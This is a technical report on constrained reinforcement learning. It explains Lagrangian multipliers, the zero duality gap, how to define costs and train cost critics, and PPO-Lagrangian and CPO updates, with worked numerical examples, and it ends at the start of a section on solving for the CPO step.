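# Separate cost critics and Lagrangian constrained policy optimization

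## The constrained decision problem and its multiplier

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured harm, called its cost, below a limit. For example, a walking robot should cover ground without falling too often, and a controller in a power network should run the network cheaply while keeping it stable. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a designer who cares about harm has to choose a rate at which to subtract it from the reward. The constrained version keeps reward and cost separate; the designer sets the limit on cost, and the training procedure works out the rate.

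### Reward, critics and PPO

An episode is one complete run of a task, from the first state to the end. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In current work a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters. Because chance affects every episode, the objective is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead is weighted at about 37% of an immediate one. A cost is a second number received at each step, used to mark unwanted events.

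A critic is a learned function V(s) that predicts the discounted reward still to come from state s. It is used to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state. The simplest estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Policy gradient methods then raise the probability of sampled actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of those with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

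The trouble with the plain method is that several rounds of optimisation on one batch of data can wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a remedy, PPO, which most of the methods below build on. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent collected the data, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

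min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where the clip function holds ρ inside the stated interval and ε is typically 0.2. An action with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.30 therefore brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.36. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: a change that worsens the objective still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39.

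### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

A Markov decision process is the standard formal model of such a task: states, actions, a reward, a discount factor, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Routledge describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. With one cost, the problem is to

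maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R is the expected discounted reward of policy π, J_C is its expected discounted cost, and d is the cost limit. The limit applies to an expectation, so if d is 25, a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of four and zero in the other three still satisfies the limit.

The Lagrangian method replaces the constraint by a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ:

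L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For any given λ the term λd is a constant, so maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. PPO can do it without alteration. What remains is to find the right λ, and formally that is the λ for which the maximum of L over policies is smallest. (Constrained policy optimization, CPO, instead builds the limit into each policy step.)

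The multiplier λ is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. An action that brings extra cost is worth taking only if the extra reward exceeds λ times that cost. If λ is too low, the agent exceeds the cost limit d, and if it is too high, the agent gives up reward it could have earned within the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) shows the same tradeoff as a curve, the frontier of the highest return attainable at each level of cost. The slope of the frontier at a given cost is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. Where the curve is smooth, the right multiplier for a limit d is the slope at d.

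### One state, two actions

The smallest problem with a trade-off between reward and cost has one state, one step and two actions. Suppose the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is d = 0.3. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of the risky action, and its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. We can see without a multiplier that the best policy takes the risky action 30% of the time.

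The Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.3), or (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ. If λ is below 1, the coefficient of p is positive and the best policy is p = 1, which far exceeds the limit. If λ is above 1, the coefficient is negative and the best policy is p = 0, which is safe but earns no reward. If λ equals 1, p drops out and every policy scores 0.3. The correct policy, p = 0.3, then only ties with all the others, so no fixed penalty selects it.

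Reward equals cost for every p, so the frontier is a straight line of slope 1, and every point on it is optimal when the multiplier is 1. A multiplier can single out a point only where the frontier bends.

Many training methods, especially those for language models, add a penalty that makes the objective nonlinear in the policy's probabilities. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far those probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) give a closed form for the best policy at a fixed multiplier. Each reference probability is multiplied by exp(S/β), where S is the action's reward after the cost penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the one-state problem, the odds of taking the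 risk become the reference odds times exp((1 − λ)/β).

Suppose the reference policy takes the risk 30% of the time, which is odds of 0.43, and let β be 0.05. At λ = 0.9 the factor is e², about 7.4, so the odds rise to 3.2 and the probability to 76%. The same calculation at other multipliers gives these values:

| Multiplier λ | Best risk rate without KL term | Best risk rate with KL term, β = 0.05 |
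|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 34% |
| 1.00 | any rate ties | 30% |
| 1.01 | 0% | 26% |
| 1.10 | 0% | 5.5% |

Now a fixed penalty works. The right multiplier is still exactly 1 only because the reference policy already sits at the cost limit; with a reference that takes the risk 60% of the time, it would be about 1.063. The practical difficulty is that λ must be set precisely. Near the solution, an error of 0.01 in λ moves the risk rate by about four percentage points, and an error of 0.1 either raises the cost to more than double the limit or loses most of the reward. A smaller β makes the response steeper, and as β approaches zero the jump from 100% to 0% returns.

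### The zero duality gap

For each λ, the dual value is the highest L that any policy can reach. A policy that respects the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the penalty never reduces its L below its reward. Every dual value is therefore an upper bound on the best reward attainable within the limit, and the smallest dual value over all λ is the tightest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between this tightest bound and the best reward within the limit. In the one-state problem, the dual value is 1 − 0.7λ up to λ = 1 and 0.3λ beyond it. Its minimum is 0.3, which is also the best reward within the limit, so the gap is zero.

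Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). One would not generally expect this, because J_R and J_C are not convex functions of the policy and non-convex problems often have a gap. In the example, the always-safe policy satisfies Slater's condition, with cost 0 against a limit of 0.3, but no policy would satisfy it if the limit were 0. Altman had earlier shown in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that linear-programming forms of the problem also have no gap under certain conditions.

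The proof replaces the policy with another variable, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and the set of shares that policies can produce is convex. So for any two policies there is a third whose reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs, just as a policy that takes the risk 30% of the time is a weighted average of always taking it and never taking it. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit. A straight line touches this curve from above at the given limit, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier.

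These conditions matter, as a small example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows. In the example, a transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds, and the policy must be robust to that uncertainty. The duality gap is nonzero, but it disappears when the two bounds coincide and there is no uncertainty left.

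Real policies are also neural networks, which cannot represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss from this. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They concede that the usual networks do not meet this assumption, because these networks generally output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. This restriction matters here because a single bell curve cannot put 30% of its weight on one manoeuvre and 70% on a quite different one.

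### Why training need not settle

The theorem concerns the problem's value and does not identify a policy that achieves it. In the one-state problem, setting λ = 1 gives the correct value, 0.3, but does not determine which policy to use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a somewhat more realistic problem. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and it must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing among the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. But if both region weights are below 1, the best policy keeps the agent at the base half the time, and if one weight exceeds both 1 and the other weight, the best policy keeps the agent in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, all policies score equally.

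Ties of this kind are common beyond this example. Constrained problems often need randomisation, as the 30% rule does, and the constrained optimum is always among the best policies at the optimal multiplier. Fixing the multiplier leaves an unconstrained decision problem, which always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. So whenever the constrained solution must randomise, at least one non-random policy ties with it at the optimal multiplier.

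A training procedure that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ has the same problem. When λ is slightly below 1, the policy takes every risk, so λ rises until it passes 1. The policy then takes no risks, and λ falls again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the policy is always the best one for the current λ, it respects the limit and comes close to the best reward on average over the run. But people deploy the policy from the point where training stops, and that policy may be badly wrong. They propose giving the policy the multiplier as an additional input and continuing to update the multiplier after training.

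Small updates do not prevent this either. The one-state Lagrangian equals 0.3 + (1 − λ)(p − 0.3), a constant plus the product of the two variables' distances from the solution. Li and colleagues analyse this form and find that simultaneous gradient steps circle the solution and drift outward. With a step size of 0.1 in the one-state case, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step until p or λ reaches the edge of its range. Li and colleagues correct each step with a prediction of the next gradient, while *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the Lagrangian. Both obtain guarantees for the last policy as well as the average. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel observe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that intermediate policies often violate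 the limit in ordinary Lagrangian training.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

Fixed penalties are still useful in some cases. Paternain and colleagues point out that varying the penalty traces out the same frontier as varying the limit, so wherever the frontier bends, each point on it has a penalty weight that selects it. If the designer knows how much reward a given harm is worth, for example because the reward is money and each collision leads to a repair bill, then a fixed penalty is the right formulation and a limit would only distort the tradeoff. A fixed penalty will also do when the task is stable and someone has the resources to search for the right value.

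The search can require many training runs. Spoor and colleagues used 2,000, training policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. The best multiplier depended heavily on the task, and on some tasks the slope of the frontier also changed considerably between cost limits. Even the selected multipliers did not always match the cost limit closely. On a task in which a simulated robot presses buttons among hazards, the multiplier selected for a limit of 10 produced an average cost of 11.4, and the one for a limit of 25 produced only 14.1. On another task, in which the robot circles inside a boundary, the fixed multiplier had the highest average return of the methods at a limit of 10, though its lead was smaller than the spread between seeds.

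Schulman and colleagues describe a similar problem in PPO with a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies. They remark that it is hard to find one coefficient that suits different problems, or even a single problem as its characteristics change during learning. The same holds for a penalty on cost, because the reward an agent can gain per unit of cost depends on what it has learned so far.

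A constraint mainly gives people a better quantity to set than a penalty. In a test by Paternain and colleagues, an agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and the shorter route uses the unsafe bridge. The agent should avoid that bridge with 99% probability. A safety engineer can debate that figure without knowing the reward. The equivalent penalty depends on the length of the detour and the loss per step. Doubling all the rewards means doubling the penalty too, but the 99% requirement stays the same.

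## Defining the cost, setting its limit and training a cost critic

The 99% requirement in the bridge problem is easy to debate because it refers to an event that anyone can check. In most tasks, the designer has more to settle before training starts: what produces a cost, whether the limit applies to a sum, an average or a probability, and how the agent will predict costs that arrive long after the action that caused them.

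### Graded and yes/no costs

A graded cost grows with the seriousness of the event. To protect the motors of simulated robots, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) based the cost of each step on the torque the robot applied and limited the average to 25%. A yes/no cost is 1 when an unwanted event occurs and 0 otherwise, which suits collisions or entering forbidden areas. A simulator can check all of these by rule. Where nobody can write such a rule, as with harmful text, a model trained on human judgements can supply the cost.

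Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prefer yes/no costs because these turn the limit into a rate of violation. Let the cost be 1 in every step where the agent shows the unwanted behaviour. The expected discounted cost is then

J_C(π) = Z · Pr(behaviour), with Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T.

Here T is the last step, and Pr(behaviour) is the probability of the behaviour at a randomly chosen step, with early steps more likely to be chosen if γ is below 1. Dividing the limit d by Z gives a rate between 0 and 1. Without discounting, Z is the number of steps, so a limit of 10 in an episode of 1,000 steps allows the behaviour in 1% of them.

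Roy and colleagues worked on video game characters that had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and keep energy above a minimum 99% of the time. A designer can easily set limits like these because they are percentages of time. Graded costs have no such natural range. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who had to run PPO without constraints to learn what costs to expect before they could choose limits. Penalty weights were even harder to choose. With two of the requirements, a search over 49 combinations of fixed weights found two that gave a good policy within the limits. With all three, a search over 343 combinations found none.

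A yes/no cost C is also easy to reverse. A designer who wants the opposite behaviour can replace C with 1 − C, which is still a penalty. Flipping the sign of a graded cost would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the agent would gain by prolonging an episode instead of ending it early.

A yes/no cost ignores severity. If a scrape and a crash both cost 1, training gives the agent no reason to prefer scrapes. Several yes/no costs with separate limits, such as 2% for any contact and 0.1% for a hard impact, recover part of the distinction. How often the signal arrives also matters. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts the violations in each episode, on the grounds that a count is a finer learning signal than a single safe/unsafe label. An episode is still safe exactly when its count is zero.

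An agent can also satisfy a list of limits without doing anything useful. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, the agent met all of them but failed the navigation task entirely, although it had coped with each limit alone. They then added a requirement of the same yes/no form, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The final policy met the limits and solved the task.

### What the limit adds up

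*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes limits that every step must meet from limits on accumulated cost. A limit on accumulated cost can apply to the expected sum, the mean, or the probability that the sum exceeds a threshold. The survey's example is an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. The relevant quantity there is the undiscounted sum of energy used, since the last kilometre drains the battery as much as the first.

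The standard constrained problem instead discounts the cost. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has weight 0.99^500, about 0.0066, so it takes 152 such violations to equal one at step 0. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the designer will accept 25 violations in each, a rate of 2.5%. Z is almost exactly 100, so the corresponding discounted limit is 2.5. The choice between these two limits changes which policies pass:

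| When the policy violates | Mean violations per episode (limit 25) | Discounted cost (limit 2.5) | Episodes with any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0, 1 and 2 only | 3 | 2.97 | 100% |
| Every step from 370 onwards | 630 | 2.42 | 100% |
| Every 40th step, starting at step 20 | 25 | 2.47 | 100% |
| Every step, in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.50 | 2.5% |

The discounted limit rules out the policy with three violations but allows the one with 630. Discounting a cost makes sense if later harm matters less, or if the episode may end at any moment. Otherwise, the limit should apply to the undiscounted sum or the average per step. These are equivalent if all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, an agent can lower the sum by ending episodes early, or lower the average by adding idle, harmless steps.

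The last two rows have the same mean count but differ greatly in how many episodes contain a violation. When a collision destroys the robot, the share of episodes with a violation is what matters. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of a violation, but that the two limits are not equivalent. Without discounting, every episode with a violation adds at least 1 to the count, so an expected count of 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain one. A low share of episodes with violations does not guarantee a low expected count, as the last row shows. Discounting makes the guarantee much weaker. A single violation in the final step then counts only 0.00004, so the limit would have to be about 0.0000004 to ensure the same 1%.

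Mestres and colleagues therefore constrain the probability directly, using a function of the whole episode that indicates whether the agent ever left the safe set. A CMDP can achieve the same effect by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later ones, if the state records whether a violation has already happened. The expected undiscounted cost then equals the probability of at least one violation. The drawback is a sparser signal, because an episode with one violation now has the same cost as an episode with 600.

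Implementers often set the limit on undiscounted cost but train the critic with a discount. Stooke and colleagues compare the undiscounted sum of costs per episode with the limit but train their critics at γ = 0.99. Roy and colleagues use the average cost over a batch, which weights early and late steps equally, but keep a discount in the critics for numerical stability. That discount was 0.9 in the smaller of their two environments.

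A critic discounts from the present state rather than the start of the episode, which makes this mixture less contradictory. At step 490, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.90, so the agent can learn to avoid it. The critic still gives little weight to harm that follows its cause by hundreds of steps. Tessler and colleagues prove that training with a discounted cost can lead to a policy within an undiscounted limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies that limit. For the torque limit, they argue that applying no torque minimises both quantities. This is enough if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point, which is hard to check for a large network.

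### One critic or two

Once the costs and the limit are fixed, the agent needs predictions of future cost. Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), the method of Tessler and colleagues, gets them from a single critic that learns to predict the discounted sum of the combined reward r − λc. RCPO raises or lowers the multiplier λ in proportion to how far the cost of sampled episodes is above or below the limit, so errors in the critic do not affect λ directly.

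The combined critic has to learn V_R − λV_C, where V_R is the value of future reward and V_C is the value of future cost. This target changes whenever λ does, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose λ rises from 1 to 2, and an action takes the agent from a state with a predicted future cost of 1 to a state with a predicted future cost of 5. The rise in λ should lower the action's advantage by almost 4. But the critic's values still weight future cost by the old λ, and only the costs in the sampled steps are weighted by the new one. Until the critic learns the new target, the update overrates actions that lead to states with high future cost. With two critics, V_R and V_C both remain valid when λ changes, and the new λ takes effect as soon as the algorithm combines them.

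Stooke and colleagues say they use separate critics because the multiplier λ may change rapidly. Their method sets λ partly from the latest violation, so λ can jump between policy updates. Roy and colleagues similarly explain that with separate critics, changing the multipliers does not alter the scale of what each critic has to predict.

RCPO avoids the problem by changing λ very slowly. Its convergence proof assumes that the critic adapts fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, so that λ is nearly constant while the critic learns. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same ordering for a method with separate reward and cost critics, where the ordering also keeps the critics up to date with the policy. In the robot experiments of Tessler and colleagues, the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for λ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the critic. The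 policy's rate was twice the critic's, so the experiments kept the slow multiplier but reversed the proof's order for the critic and policy. Stooke and colleagues object that a slow multiplier may allow many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

A combined critic is somewhat easier to keep up to date in off-policy training, where the agent learns from earlier steps stored in a replay buffer. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) trains one critic on r − λc but stores each step's cost separately, so the algorithm can recompute old combined rewards with the current λ. The critic still has to relearn its predictions.

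The argument for two critics is sound but has little direct evidence behind it. Neither Stooke and colleagues nor Roy and colleagues compared one critic with two while holding everything else fixed, and a search found no such experiment. The results for RCPO don't settle the question either. On six simulated robots, RCPO kept average torque between 15.2% and 26.7% against a limit of 25%, with three of the six slightly above the limit, but this experiment compared it with fixed penalties. In a grid world where a rover must avoid rocks, RCPO converged faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method without a critic for the penalised return, which supports having a critic but doesn't show whether a second one helps.

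*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) compares cost critics in a controlled experiment. One variant replaces a critic that predicts the probability of reaching an unsafe state with an ordinary discounted cost critic, and another uses only the cost already incurred. These variants test what the cost critic should predict, but not whether to use one critic or two. A direct test would run the same PPO code with one critic and with two, updating the multiplier λ at several speeds. If staleness is the real problem, the two versions should perform alike when λ changes slowly and diverge when it changes quickly.

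Using two critics has practical advantages that do not depend on this result. The designer can give costs a different discount factor from rewards, inspect the two predictions separately, and correct their errors in opposite directions.

### Training the cost critic

The cost critic has the same form as the reward critic. For a step with cost c_t, the simplest target is

y_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}),

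without the second term if the episode ends there. Training minimises the average of (V_C(s_t) − y_t)² and treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient. The critic can only predict from what the state contains. Roy and colleagues therefore gave their agent its energy level, readings of nearby lava and the rate of each violation so far in the episode.

To turn predictions into advantages, Tessler and colleagues and Stooke and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the latter for reward and cost alike. It starts from the one-step prediction error for cost,

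δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t),

which is positive when the step turned out costlier than the critic predicted. The cost advantage of the action at step t adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

A_C = δ_t + (γκ)δ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The GAE parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. Most papers call it λ, but this report uses λ for the multiplier. At κ = 0, the estimate uses one sampled step and relies on the critic for the rest. At κ = 1, it uses all the sampled future costs, which removes most of the dependence on the critic but adds noise from all the later steps.

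Tessler and colleagues set γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, so each step after the action multiplies an error's weight by 0.9405. The weight is 0.29 after 20 steps and 0.002 after 100. Stooke and colleagues use κ = 0.97, which raises these weights to 0.44 and 0.017.

The critic must therefore predict a violation 100 steps ahead for the action that causes it to be penalized much. Suppose an action makes such a violation certain, while the chance under the policy's average action is 10%. An accurate critic predicts the violation as soon as the agent enters the new state. The discounted cost is 0.99^100, or 0.37, against an average of 0.04, so the action's cost advantage is 0.33. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, the action's cost advantage is only 0.002, about 150 times smaller. The largest penalties then go to the steps just before the violation, when it may already have been unavoidable.

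### How cost critics fail

A critic can learn to predict almost zero because costs are rare. If one state in 1,000 leads to a cost of 1 and the others lead to none, predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of only 0.001, so learning the correct values can reduce the loss by at most that amount. Some batches will also contain no violations. Stooke and colleagues collect 13,312 steps per batch. If violations are independent and occur at a rate of one per 10,000 steps, about a quarter of such batches would contain none.

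This failure is easy to miss in the logs because the cost critic's loss is close to zero from the beginning, even though the episodes still record violations. A better check is the share of the variance in the targets that the predictions explain, 1 − Var(y − V_C)/Var(y), which is 0 for a constant prediction and 1 for a perfect one. More frequent or graded costs help the critic, as do larger batches.

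Cost is also underestimated because, whenever λ is above zero, the policy update favours actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by mistake. If two actions both have a true cost of 1 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.75. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the error grows because each low estimate becomes part of the target for other states. At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.01 in every target accumulates to 1. Old data in a replay buffer increase the error because they come from policies unlike the current one. In the paper's test, SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of the off-policy method soft actor-critic (SAC), severely underestimated cost and did poorly at staying within its limit.

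*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes violations during training mainly to this bias, both in Lagrangian methods and in methods such as CPO. It corrects the estimate by adding a memory-based cost. The off-policy paper instead replaces the predicted cost with an upper confidence bound. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) computes such a bound from the predictions of several cost critics, by adding k times their standard deviation to their mean. A larger k gives more protection but leaves fewer policies that count as safe.

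*Don't Trade Off Safety* also argues that cost critics need to be more accurate than reward critics, because a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly, while a cost critic that underestimates cost can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. This is convincing when the algorithm compares predicted cost with a limit. It is only partly true of a Lagrangian update, which subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. If the reward critic doubles every difference between actions, their ranking stays the same but the effective weight on cost is halved.

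A cautious estimate is low for reward but high for cost, so *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same correction term in both critics and reverses its sign for cost. Many off-policy methods train two copies of each reward critic and take the lower prediction to guard against overestimation. Roy and colleagues' printed algorithm also takes the minimum for the cost critics, which favours underestimating cost. Their agents still kept to the limits, probably in part because the multiplier λ is updated from measured costs and can rise until it makes up for a low prediction. If the multiplier used the critic's estimate instead, the same bias would make an unsafe policy appear to satisfy the limit.

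One can detect underestimation by comparing V_C at the start of each episode with the discounted cost that follows, using the same discount factor for both. Occasional gaps are noise, but predictions that are too low on average in batch after batch indicate bias. In the third row of the table above, a correct critic would predict 2.47 for an episode with 25 violations.

Normalisation can spoil even accurate predictions. Implementations of PPO commonly divide advantages by their standard deviation in the batch. If the code does this separately for reward and cost, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_C, the combined advantage is proportional to

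A_R − λ(σ_R/σ_C)A_C.

The effective multiplier is therefore λσ_R/σ_C. With σ_R = 2 and σ_C = 0.5, it is 4λ. If σ_C falls to 0.05 as the agent becomes safer, it rises to 40λ, even though λ is unchanged. Small fluctuations in cost then have as much influence as serious violations did earlier. Rescaling by a fixed constant avoids this problem because it only changes the units of λ. Stooke and colleagues, for example, divide all costs by 10. When the problem occurs, λ drifts while cost and reward stay level, and logging σ_R and σ_C alongside λ reveals the cause.

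One way to avoid this is to combine the advantages first and then divide by a single standard deviation, which preserves the relative weight of reward and cost. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, instead recommend normalising each advantage separately before combining them for GRPO, a method that compares several samples from the same prompt and has no critic. They found this more stable but acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Their experiments do not settle which order is better for PPO with a cost critic.

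A rising critic loss may also have a cause outside the critic. Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible requirement of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Until then, the requirement's multiplier kept growing, the policy updates became larger, the critic loss diverged and performance collapsed. The agent had separate critics throughout, which protect the predictions from changes in the weighting of cost but not from a policy that changes faster than any critic can track.

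## Updating the policy with PPO-Lagrangian or CPO

The two critics give every sampled action a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, which the policy update must combine into a single change in the network's parameters. PPO-Lagrangian weights them with a multiplier λ that it carries over from one batch to the next. At every update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead computes the step expected to earn the most reward while keeping the cost within its limit, without carrying over a multiplier.

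### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Stooke and colleagues describe the usual loop. With a single cost, it runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. For every step, store the state, the action, its probability, the reward and the cost.
2. Average the total cost per episode. This is the estimate of J_C.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a learning rate.
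4. Compute A_R and A_C for every step, using the two critics.
5. Combine them as A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
6. Take several rounds of gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, with A as the advantage.
7. Refit both critics to the rewards and costs in the batch.

If the limit is 25, the batch's average episode cost is 27 and η is 0.01, step 3 raises λ by 0.02. But if episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average over 13 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, so λ will often move the wrong way for a batch or two.

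Implementations differ in whether they update λ or the policy first. Stooke and colleagues update λ first, so the policy step already reflects the latest costs. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) updates it afterwards, which delays each correction by one batch. It also stops the gradient steps early if the new policy's KL divergence from the old one passes a threshold. Refitting the critics before or after the policy update makes no difference, provided the algorithm has already computed the advantages and the networks share no parameters.

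### The multiplier and the step size

Stooke and colleagues introduced the division by 1 + λ in step 5 because a large λ can otherwise change the parameters too much and destabilise learning. The constrained problem itself does not require the division. Because 1 + λ is positive, dividing by it changes neither the sign of any combined advantage nor the ranking of actions. After the division, reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ). These weights are equal at λ = 1, and at λ = 9 they are 10% and 90%. Because they always add up to 1, the combined gradient can never be longer than the longer of the two separate gradients.

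Suppose a robot faces a hazard on the way to its goal and has four equally likely actions. The last two columns of the table give the combined advantage, after the division, at two values of λ.

| Action | A_R | A_C | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the hazard | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| Take the detour | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Wait | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
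| Turn back | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.80 | −0.10 |

At λ = 0.5, the update favours driving through the hazard over everything else. At λ = 2, it makes this action less likely. The change happens at λ = 2.0/1.5, or about 1.33, where the extra reward equals λ times the extra cost. The detour is favourable at every λ because it is better than average on both reward and cost. Turning back would become favourable above λ = 2.5 and waiting above λ = 5, so a multiplier that climbs too high trains the robot to avoid the task.

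At λ = 20, driving through the hazard would have a combined advantage of 2 − 30 = −28. Dividing by 1 + λ reduces this to −1.33, about the same size as the other values in the table. But reward then has less than 5% of the weight, so the agent learns very little about its task until λ falls. The division has no effect if the code later divides the combined advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor.

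The simpler way to clip is to put the combined advantage into PPO's formula. Stooke and colleagues and Belouadah and colleagues instead clip the reward and cost terms separately. For cost, Belouadah and colleagues take the larger of the clipped and unclipped values, because a lower cost is better. Both methods give the same gradient as long as an action's new probability stays within 20% of the old one. They differ, for example, when λ = 2 and the probability of driving through the hazard has fallen by more than 20%. The combined version then has zero gradient for that action. In the separate version, only the cost term has zero gradient, so the reward term pushes the probability back up towards the edge of the interval.

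With either kind of clipping, the limit d enters the policy update only through λ. Steps 4 to 6 do not predict the new policy's cost. If λ is too small for what the agent has just learned, the update can push the cost far above the limit, and the algorithm cannot detect this until it collects the next batch.

### How CPO predicts the cost of a new policy

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to make that prediction before the step. It starts from a known identity. The change in discounted cost from a policy π to a policy π′ is exactly 1/(1 − γ) times the average of A_C, where the advantages belong to π but the states and actions come from running π′. Nobody has run π′ yet, so CPO uses the states that π visited. This accounts for the different actions π′ takes in those states, but ignores that those actions lead to different states later.

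The paper's main theorem bounds the error. For cost it gives

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) + 2γε_C·E[D_TV]/(1 − γ)².

The averages E are over the states that π visits, with discounting giving early states more weight, and the actions in E[A_C] come from π′. D_TV is the total variation distance between the two policies in a state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. The same expression, written for reward and with the last term subtracted, is a lower bound on the new policy's reward.

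The last term is large because a different action at an early step can alter every later state. The proof shows that the changes in the share of time spent in each state, summed over all states, are at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV. Each unit of that shift can add at most ε_C to the error in the estimated cost advantage per step, and the other factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts a cost per step into a discounted total. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest distance between the policies in any single state. The average distance is less pessimistic, and we can estimate it from a batch of data.

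One could maximise the lower bound on reward while keeping the upper bound on cost below d. Starting from a policy within the limit, this update would never reduce the reward or break the limit. But when γ is close to 1, the terms that penalise change are so steep that the steps would be very small. CPO therefore drops those terms and restricts the size of the step directly. It solves

maximise E[A_R] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ,

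where π_k is the current policy. The last condition defines a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which the predictions should be fairly accurate.

### Solving for the step

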